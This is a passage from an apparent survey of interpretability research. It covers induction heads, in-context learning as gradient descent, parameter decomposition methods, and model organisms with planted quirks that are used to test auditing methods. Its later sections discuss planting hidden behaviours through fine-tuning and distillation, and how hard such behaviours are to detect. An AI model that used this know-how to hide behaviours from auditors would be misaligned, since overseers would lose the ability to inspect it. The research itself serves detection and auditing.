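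*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that after the phase change, the in-context learning score was about the same in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted every token better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The similar scores should have raised more doubt at the time, because large models are much better than tiny ones at picking up a task from a few examples. The score can't be measuring that ability, so an explanation of the score may not explain the ability.

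### Function vectors

Most people who write about in-context learning mean few-shot learning, which the score misses. The prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and the model has to continue with "small". An induction head that only copies is little help here, because "small" does not appear in the prompt.

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently proposed another mechanism, in which some attention heads produce a "function vector" that represents the task. For example, researchers can average these heads' outputs over many prompts about opposites and add the result to the model's activations while it reads a prompt with no useful examples. The model then tends to answer with opposites.

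Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had come next the first time. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and calculated

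score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).

A head scores highly if its usual output is enough to restore some of the lost information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads for induction with the top 2% for function vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, each group has about 20 of the 1,024 heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors, so the two groups are still related.

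### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

This relationship makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Earlier researchers had seen this too and taken it as evidence for induction. But some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test and left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. When they instead removed function-vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. They tested this on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to identify the function-vector heads.

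In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot learning, but the difference in importance grew with model size. Someone who studied only the smallest model would therefore have misjudged how much each kind mattered in the largest.

Olsson and colleagues' loss measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their use of one name for two abilities. But in the smallest models, removing either kind of head changed the loss measure little more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' ablations of small models.

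The finding revises the earlier claim, but induction heads probably still help large models use repeated text, and they may help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

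They suggest that models may first learn induction as a simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, then replace it once they learn something better. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change might be doing several jobs at once, so induction accounts for a smaller share of their attention. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to explain under the second account. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that their case was stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, since other mechanisms could develop later without changing the in-context learning score.

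The comparison calls for caution, partly because it favors function-vector heads, even on new tasks. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, which is close to what the final test measures, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. Researchers also have an account of how induction heads work, but so far they have mainly described the effect of function-vector heads, which leaves open how these heads work out what the task is. And Llama 2, the only model from outside the Pythia and GPT-2 families, had very low function-vector scores, though Yin and Steinhardt could not establish why.

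*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tasks that depend heavily on induction heads in larger models. The models had to predict synthetic token sequences from the pattern in the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage. Because the sequences were artificial, the models could not rely on knowledge from training. In the tasks that favored function vectors, the model mostly knew the answers already and only needed to identify the task from the prompt.

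An induction head can be essential to one kind of in-context learning and dispensable for another in models of similar size. Finding one in a model does not show which role it plays. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes this distinction in its title and applies it to models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters trained under four regimes, comparing the effect of removing each layer's most induction-like heads with that of removing random heads. Induction heads nonetheless remain a standard example in the field, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three parts of their 2026 survey. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so applying their conclusion to current frontier models would again mean extrapolating from smaller ones.

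### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A second explanation of in-context learning came from networks trained on artificial regression problems. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, calculates how the model's error depends on its weights, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer does something equivalent while it reads a prompt. In this account, the transformer's own weights stay fixed, but its activations change as if it were training a small model on the examples in the prompt.

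Their construction is short enough to follow in full. The prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an unknown linear rule y = Wx, followed by a new input x. To find W by gradient descent, one would reduce the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ |Wxᵢ − yᵢ|².

Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ,

and the prediction for the new input is

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

An attention head can compute the last expression directly, with x as its query, the xᵢ as its keys and the yᵢ as its values. It compares x with each example's input and adds up the answers, weighted by how well the inputs match. This requires linear attention, which uses the query-key products as weights without changing them. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, which turns them into positive proportions that sum to 1.

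Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). For the input 3, the head predicts (η/2)(2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 15η, which equals the correct answer, 6, if the step size η is 0.4. With the same step size, it would predict only 2.4 if both examples were (1, 2). One step rarely gives the exact answer, so the best a single layer can do is learn a step size that works well on average.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that training can produce this construction. They trained a single layer of linear attention on many random regression problems, each with ten examples. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the construction so closely that a network halfway between the two had the same loss. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context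 Learner* (2023) proves that no other solution does better for one layer of linear attention. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) reaches a similar result, under some assumptions about the starting weights, for predicting the next element of a sequence, a task closer to language modeling.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain descent steps. Their behavior fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps,

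xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ,

where X contains all the inputs and γ is a small constant. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. For networks with five separate layers, however, the researchers could no longer match the weights by a simple rescaling, and the case rested more on behavior. Researchers also disagree about what larger toy networks do. As Shen and colleagues recount, a parallel study by Akyürek and colleagues found that only small transformers resembled gradient descent, while larger ones came closer to calculating the exact least-squares solution.

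### The connection with induction heads

The two explanations are closer than they look. Suppose each token in the vocabulary has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, xᵢ is a token in the text and yᵢ is the token after it. Then xᵢ · x is 1 if xᵢ is the same token as x, and 0 otherwise. The formula for one descent step becomes

prediction = (η/N) × the sum of yᵢ over earlier occurrences of x,

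which gives each token a score proportional to how often it has followed x. This is essentially what an induction head does. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

They also found a counterpart to the previous-token head. When they put inputs and answers in separate tokens, a two-layer network's first layer learned to combine each token with its neighbor. It needed softmax to learn this. The second layer then matched one step of gradient descent.

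Because of this overlap, researchers can describe one mechanism in very different terms. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of "mesa-optimizers", models that have learned to run their own optimization process, whereas von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. An induction head in a language model fits both accounts, so finding one is not separate evidence for gradient descent. The gradient-descent account adds something new only where it predicts more than matching and copying.

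### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that researchers had shown what transformers can do when trained for the purpose, but not what language models actually do. They pointed to differences in the data, the weights and the effect of example order.

The toy networks train only on lists of inputs and answers from the same kind of problem they are tested on, so any network that does well must have learned to fit a rule to examples. Language models train on web pages, books and code, and nobody trains them specifically to do regression in a prompt. Their in-context learning is a side effect of predicting text, and it may work differently.

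The construction also requires unusual weights. Shen and colleagues calculated that if LLaMA-7B followed it literally, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Shen and colleagues also found a period in GPT-J's training when its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing, so the ability does not depend on one exact set of weights.

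The order of examples allows a more direct comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent. Gradient descent averages over all the examples before each update, so their order makes no difference. Language models can give quite different answers when the same examples are reordered. In one experiment, LLaMA-7B received eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the training algorithm was sensitive to order.

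Finally, Shen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with actual gradient descent on four classification datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they would otherwise have put in the prompt, changing either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer. The fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer of their ten most probable next tokens than two prompted runs with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, with accuracy of 36–49% on eight examples, depending on the dataset, and 65–75% on 512. The researchers suspect that the prompt partly serves to identify a task the model has already learned, which would also fit with function vectors.

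### How defenders can reply

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and they said the findings applied to small transformers and simple regression problems. But their formal hypothesis doesn't include these limits, and they speculated that in-context learning in language models comes from similar mechanisms. Shen and colleagues had good reason to test the general claim, though they concede that the universal version they tested may be too strong.

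Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the construction is not unique, which gives a defender a good answer to the argument about zeros. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, so the key and query matrices can be dense as long as their product has the right form. Rotating the residual stream would make even the product dense without changing what the model computes. The same freedom could explain how GPT-J kept its ability while its weights changed.

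Language models' sensitivity to the order of examples is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out the gradient descent account. Every example in the construction can draw on every other, while a token in a language model can draw only on what comes before it. In a deep model, the first example is therefore updated with less information than the last, so order would affect the result even if each layer performed something like a gradient descent step. This could explain some of the sensitivity, but a defender would still have to show that it explains as much as language models exhibit.

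The fine-tuning comparison also tests something slightly different from the proposal. It changes LLaMA's billions of weights, whereas the proposal involves training a small model represented in LLaMA's activations. Shen and colleagues tried two plausible locations for such a model but could not search every possible one.

These replies protect the hypothesis but make it harder to test. If the small model could be anywhere, use any features and only approximate gradient descent, few observations would count against the hypothesis. Defenders would make a stronger case by locating the small model inside a particular language model and predicting how editing it would change the language model's answers. Researchers did roughly this with the board in Othello-GPT.

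### What recurs and how much it explains

Judged by representation, computation and the share of behavior they explain, induction heads transfer only in part.

Induction heads can work in different ways. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues reverse-engineered, the key at each position records the preceding token. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different method, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after that one. Both methods lead to the same token, so a test based on attention patterns would not distinguish them. They could not fully reverse-engineer the heads in their large models, where MLPs make the weights much harder to read.

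The computation recurs more reliably if it is defined as matching an earlier context and copying what came next. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do this in every model they examined with more than one layer, and at least some heads in large models match similar meanings as well as identical tokens. How much behavior this explains depends on the task. It explains a large share for repeated or artificial sequences, probably a substantial share of the benefit models get from long texts, and a small share for few-shot tasks in the models above a billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

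For gradient descent, researchers have not even shown that language models use the same representation as the toy networks. In the toy networks, the examples' inputs and answers occupy known places in each token's vector, and researchers can compare the weights with a formula. Shen and colleagues found no matching structure in LLaMA-7B, although their tests could have missed one. Their comparisons of behavior are evidence against ordinary gradient descent but do not rule out looser versions. Until researchers identify a mechanism in a language model, they cannot sensibly estimate how much of its in-context learning gradient descent explains.

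The two explanations came from similarly small networks trained on different data. Induction heads were found in models trained to predict ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur, and training larger models on such text favors induction heads for the same reason. The regression networks were trained on a task that favors learning gradient descent, which predicting text mostly does not. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a toy model's training data can matter more than its size in determining whether an explanation applies to larger models.

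## Whether methods tested on networks with known answers work on production models

Researchers also use small networks to test their methods, which might work on production models even if the mechanisms they find in toy models do not recur there. If a method gets the mechanism wrong in a network researchers already understand, they can notice a defect that would be harder to spot in a larger network. Getting it right shows only that the method works under those conditions.

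### How researchers obtain a known answer

The most certain way to know a network's mechanism is to write it by hand. Lindner and colleagues' compiler turns a program into network weights, so a researcher can compare a method's output with the original program line by line. But the compiled weights contain no superposition, so a method that cannot handle superposition could easily pass this test. In InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to contain a circuit specified in advance. Those weights come from training, but a person still designed the circuit.

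Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without using a network. They choose a list of directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and check whether the autoencoder recovers the list. This test assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which may not be true of language models. It also cannot show how the autoencoder would handle other structures, such as the circle in which some language models represent the days of the week, unless researchers build them into the artificial activations.

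Researchers can also train a network on a simple task and infer its mechanism from the task. This is the least reliable method, because the network may solve the task in a way they did not expect. Casper knew the rule behind his second challenge, but the transformer had learned to interpolate between examples rather than apply it.

### Splitting weights into components

Largely the same researchers applied parameter decomposition first to toy networks and then to language models. The method splits up a model's weights, rather than its activations as sparse autoencoders do. In the first version, by Braun and colleagues, every component was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers.

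Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method much cheaper. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece measures how much of the direction v an activation contains and writes a proportional amount in the direction u. In a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a piece needs 3,840 numbers rather than about 2.4 million. There can be more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

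Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so SPD also requires that as few pieces as possible matter on any given input. For each piece, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or do anything in between. The training penalizes any change this causes in the network's output, and it separately penalizes high importance. The auxiliary networks therefore learn to give a piece high importance only when the network needs it.

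Ordinary ablation can miss important pieces whose effects cancel, and SPD guards against this by removing random amounts of each piece. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that always removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could discard both. If 90% of the first and 20% of the second remain, however, the score changes by 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, so SPD has to count both as important.

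The same requirement rules out a lookup table, in which a separate piece for each training example gives the right output on that example and has no importance elsewhere. A lookup table would reproduce the network's behavior without explaining it. It fails the requirement because pieces made for other examples spoil the output when they are left partly switched on.

### Results on toy networks

SPD did well on the toy model of superposition. In the version with five features and two dimensions, the right answer is one piece for each column of the weight matrix. SPD could use up to 20 pieces, but it used five and left the others close to zero. The five pointed in the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and were 99.3% as long. An earlier method by Braun and colleagues had produced pieces that were about 10% too short.

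The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the network's two steps. Two pieces are enough to describe this matrix in two dimensions, but a method that splits too finely could produce a separate piece for every feature that passes through. SPD found two pieces, while the earlier method failed on this network.

A third test shows that a "known" answer can be uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on Braun and colleagues' network with 50 neurons and 100 features, which Bhagat and colleagues later re-examined. For the matrix leading into the neurons, they expected one piece per feature, and SPD found 100. For the matrix leading out, they did not know what to expect. The earlier method had found about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that are almost always active together, as if the whole matrix were one mechanism. They concluded that SPD was right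 and that the earlier method had been run with a poor setting. Their reasons are plausible, including that SPD's pieces match the original weights more closely. But they used SPD's result to decide what the correct answer was for this matrix, so that result is not an independent test of SPD.

SPD's results also depended on how strongly it penalized importance. If the penalty was too weak, a single feature activated many pieces in the incoming matrix, and if it was too strong, the outgoing matrix broke into too many pieces and importances fell well below 1. Researchers can see which setting gives the expected pieces on a toy network, but on a language model they have to judge from indirect signs, such as how well the pieces reproduce the output.

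### From toy networks to a small language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained to form an induction head, and to GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The paper warns that with so little text, most of the model's weights are irrelevant, and SPD's training can write new computation into the unused pieces. The resulting circuit may be smaller than the model's own, and so give a false account of the model.

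In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They left out only the embedding and final output matrices. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), differs from SPD in two main ways.

First, in addition to random removals, VPD searches for the most harmful combination of changes to supposedly unimportant pieces and trains against it. Random removals seldom include the most damaging combinations.

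Second, it adds a penalty for pieces that are important too often. Under the original penalty, SPD could merge mechanisms that are never active together. Suppose eight mechanisms are each needed on a different one of eight tokens, and their sum is simple enough to be a single piece. The merged piece is important eight times, and eight separate pieces are important once each, so the original penalty is 8 either way. The new penalty for a piece that is fully important on n tokens is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This raises the merged piece's penalty to 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, while the total for the separate pieces stays at 8. A theoretical toy network with 64 circuits shows the problem clearly, and the researchers had also seen pieces in some of their decompositions that seemed to have two unrelated functions.

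They also replaced SPD's tiny importance predictors, each of which sees one number, with a transformer that reads activations from all layers.

VPD had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them had some importance at each token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after less than 12% of its training, so the active pieces miss much of what it learned later.

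The tendency to leave spare pieces unused did carry over from the toy networks. SPD had shown it on the identity matrix, and VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces across a set of runs whose capacity varied eightfold. The transcoders used for comparison, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, used most of their capacity. This makes it less likely that the number of pieces VPD uses merely reflects how many the researchers allowed.

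The decomposition also showed that attention behavior can be spread across heads, which looking at individual heads would miss. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, but this behavior comes largely from two pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that each span several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Studies that count previous-token heads, such as Trott's, may therefore be treating one mechanism as several.

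### How well the pieces hold up

VPD is supposed to find pieces that, when unimportant, can be removed in any combination. In the language model, this holds only against a weak search for damaging combinations, and a longer search finds combinations of "unimportant" pieces that matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320.

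Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it would be too strict to require a decomposition to withstand every possible removal of unimportant pieces. An unused part of a network can still interfere slightly, and a determined search can find removals whose small effects add up. The practical question is whether anyone would ever make those removals. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens one of the method's main promises. If the unimportant pieces were truly irrelevant, researchers could explain one input at a time and then combine the explanations into an account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

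A circuit for closing brackets shows how much the choice of test matters. After an opening angle bracket and "u, v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Fourteen pieces of the model are enough to predict that bracket when the others are removed in the expected way, but they fail completely when the others are changed adversarially. For a closely related prediction, a circuit that survived an adversarial search contained 162 pieces. The small circuit shows some of the main paths, but much less of the computation.

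The researchers also found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon and changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between producing the surprised face and leaving other text unaffected. The researchers call the case cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

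### A rival method on larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with the paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also splits a matrix into simple pieces, but it ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations, so the piece is active only when the feature is. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas VPD learns from the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

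The comparison used an intruder test, in which a language model sees five passages and has to pick the odd one out. One piece is active on four of the passages, and a different piece is active on the fifth. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
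| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with ASPD's local training signal | 43% | 25% | 24% |

In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders on a similar test, once they ignored pieces with very low importance. In the two larger models, which have billions of parameters, VPD scores at or near chance even with such a filter. The small model's result therefore did not hold in the larger ones, at least in these experiments.

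VPD's failure is not conclusive. Cao and colleagues, who have a competing method, ran VPD themselves and tested it on single matrices rather than whole models. VPD's predecessors were also sensitive to their settings. But anyone who wants to use VPD on a production model now has to show that it can do better.

ASPD's success is also hard to interpret. It drops two requirements central to SPD: that the pieces add up to the original weights, and that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But without them, training does not rule out pieces that behave well on typical text without corresponding to the model's own mechanisms.

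Two other tests support ASPD. In Qwen 3 8B, removing the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature changed that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. VPD's pieces did no better than random ones. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the pieces with the known circuit for indirect object identification, which gave them a partial answer to check against. Pieces matched several parts of the circuit. For example, removing one pair largely suppressed the characteristic attention pattern of a head that normally helps later heads avoid copying the repeated name. Some pieces were too broad, including one that responded to any token after a name, when the circuit needs to distinguish the token after "John".

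By September 2026, researchers had decomposed whole models up to the size of GPT-2 small and single matrices in a model with 8 billion parameters. They had not yet explained how the pieces interact in the nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show which pieces influence which others but are not enough on their own to calculate the model's output.

### Interpretability scores on random networks

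Intruder tests give high scores to pieces that are active on similar passages. The usual automatic scores for sparse autoencoders measure much the same thing by checking how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity. Neither method needs ground truth, so both are easy to run on production models.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative automated interpretability scores are. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. In many settings, latents from the random models' autoencoders scored similarly to those from the trained models' autoencoders. The autoencoders also reconstructed the two kinds of activations about equally well.

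A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so the latents of an autoencoder trained on its activations cannot represent anything the network learned. They can still be easy to describe. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations at "Tuesday" will usually differ from those at "carburetor". The autoencoder could therefore find a direction that is active on "Tuesday" and get a good description for it, even though that direction reflects only the input.

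The control does not show that autoencoders find only this kind of feature in trained models. Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge by increasing one latent, which nobody could do with a random network, so interventions provide evidence that the scores do not. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparison with randomized models and measures of how abstract a feature is. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest the same weakness, but they made the autoencoders nearly random instead of the model.

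The finding also bears on parameter decomposition. A score of 57% on an intruder test is far above chance, but the more informative baseline would be the method's score on a randomized version of the same model. If that score were also around 57%, we would learn little from the test about what training had put into the weights.

### Planting an answer in a language model

Model organisms are large networks in which researchers have planted a behavior. The researchers know what the behavior is, though not necessarily how the weights produce it, so they can test whether a method reveals it to someone who does not know what to look for.

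In early tests, methods that read a model's activations often uncovered secrets planted by fine-tuning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual way of planting these secrets made them unrealistically easy to find. They gave models with about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.

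They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six involved fine-tuning the otherwise finished model on sample conversations, on documents that describe or imply the quirk, or on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh added the quirk to the preference data originally used to help turn the base model into an assistant, to approximate how a behavior might arise in normal development. This produced 61 model organisms, including some based on a second model and some repeats.

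A stronger quirk would be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the organism made by the seventh method. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers set aside a group of submarine organisms because a language model too often guessed the quirk from their ordinary output.

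They then applied four methods. The first used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to examine the organism while it dealt with unrelated topics. In the second, they took the average difference between the organism's activations and a reference model's, added that difference to the organism's activations as it wrote, and had another language model guess the quirk from the text. The other two methods, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into words.

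The results varied widely among organisms with the same quirk, and no training method consistently produced the organisms that were easiest to interpret. The rankings changed with the quirk, the interpretability method and sometimes the base model. Organisms from the seventh method were usually among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated text, which is meant to make a test more realistic, made no reliable difference. Across eight comparisons using oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

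The largest drop in accuracy came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from conversations written by a teacher organism. Oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained organisms and 16.3% for distilled ones. Among the distilled organisms, accuracy was 28.9% if the teacher had learned from sample conversations and 5.6% if it had learned from preferences.

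Chance in training does not seem to explain these differences. The scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training with the examples in a different order, though they did this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

### What the variation could mean

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may leave a trace because the training text is often unlike what the model would write. A distilled organism learns from a teacher's ordinary answers and may not acquire this trace. If so, some earlier successes measured how well a method detects recent, unusual training. That could be useful, but a behavior that developed gradually over normal training might leave no such trace.

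Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to expect side effects of this kind. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether lessons about supervised fine-tuning (training on written examples of the desired answers) carry over from one area of research to another. Their "toy models" are full language models with around 4 billion parameters, and only the trained behavior is simple.

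One lesson from work on model organisms is that a model can lose some of its general ability when it learns from text written by a different model. In two toy settings, a model with 4 billion parameters did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, after learning from explanations written by GPT-4.1 than after learning from its own rewrites of them. Rewrites by a more capable model, Sonnet 5, also lowered its score, while those by a larger model from its own family did about as little damage as its own. Closeness to the model's own way of writing therefore seems to matter more than the writer's ability. However, the model's own rewrites taught the intended behavior less strongly.

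The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow a written philosophy. Mixing the model's own ordinary answers into the training recovered most of the lost ability and kept the trained behavior. Adding those answers only afterwards also restored the ability but eroded the behavior. A planted behavior can thus depend on the order of training as well as its content, and a model organism may differ from its original model in more than the behavior researchers meant to add.

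De la Fuente and Conmy's simplest experiment shows that researchers can choose a behavior and every training example and still not know what makes the behavior generalize. They trained a model to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then gave it other kinds of questions. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When the training examples began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, and they cannot explain why.

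These experiments show that some lessons about training transfer between simple and more realistic behaviors, which is encouraging for research on model organisms. They did not test interpretability methods, so they don't show whether a method for reading activations would transfer too.

### Why researchers still use model organisms

The model organisms whose quirks are hardest to detect are not necessarily the most realistic. Distillation makes quirks hard to find, but it doesn't resemble how most undesired behaviors arise. Szablewski and colleagues designed their seventh training method to resemble normal model development, but it changes only one late stage of training, and they expect behaviors acquired earlier to be even harder to detect. Their models were also small, and a quirk such as a fondness for Italian food may be stored very differently from a disposition to deceive.

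The findings undermine any claim that a method works because it succeeded on one model organism, or on several made the same way. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark designers to vary the training method and base model as well as the quirk, to make the organisms show the quirk equally strongly, and to include distilled organisms, which are difficult test cases that take few resources to make. Each method would then have a range of scores, and someone choosing a method to audit a production model should give more weight to the bottom of that range than to its average.

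The tests should also resemble the intended use. The methods generally did best when they could compare a model organism with a reference model, but someone auditing a production model often has no version of it that lacks only the suspected behavior. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers in the earlier exercise uncover a model organism's hidden goal but gave Szablewski and colleagues little usable signal, so either result alone would give an auditor the wrong expectations.

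A model organism can expose a faulty method even if it is unrealistic. If a method misses a model's fixation on submarines that appears whenever someone mentions the navy, an auditor should not rely on that method to rule out a behavior that appears rarely. Model organisms also have no obvious substitute. Natural behaviors in production models are more realistic, but researchers can seldom confirm their causes. Toy networks with known mechanisms cannot hold a false belief about baking or conceal one.

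## What cost and access allow researchers to study

Researchers' choice of network depends partly on their budget and on which models' internals they can access. A laptop is enough to train a network to add modulo 113, but few people outside Anthropic can examine Claude's activations.

### The work at each scale

The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues costs almost nothing to train. It has roughly 200,000 weights, and each sum takes three tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With about 3,830 training pairs and 14,000 passes through them, that makes

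6 × 200,000 × 3 × 3,830 × 14,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers, could train the small addition network in under half a second at 50% efficiency. A real run takes longer because such small matrices leave most of the chip idle. Researchers can then test the network on all 12,769 possible sums and learn its exact accuracy. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, so researchers can test only a sample of them.

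Nanda's twelve toy language models are already trained, and researchers can load any of them with one line of code in TransformerLens, a free library. Finding something to explain is harder. One reader told Nanda that they had loaded a one-layer model and felt lost because they did not know what it could do. Nanda suggested running the model on a lot of text and looking for tokens that it predicts much better than a similar model without MLPs does.

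Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a production model takes far more compute than training just one. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained them at three points in each layer of Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. A single autoencoder takes fairly little compute. One with about 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, so 8 billion activations would take about a day. But the release contains over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

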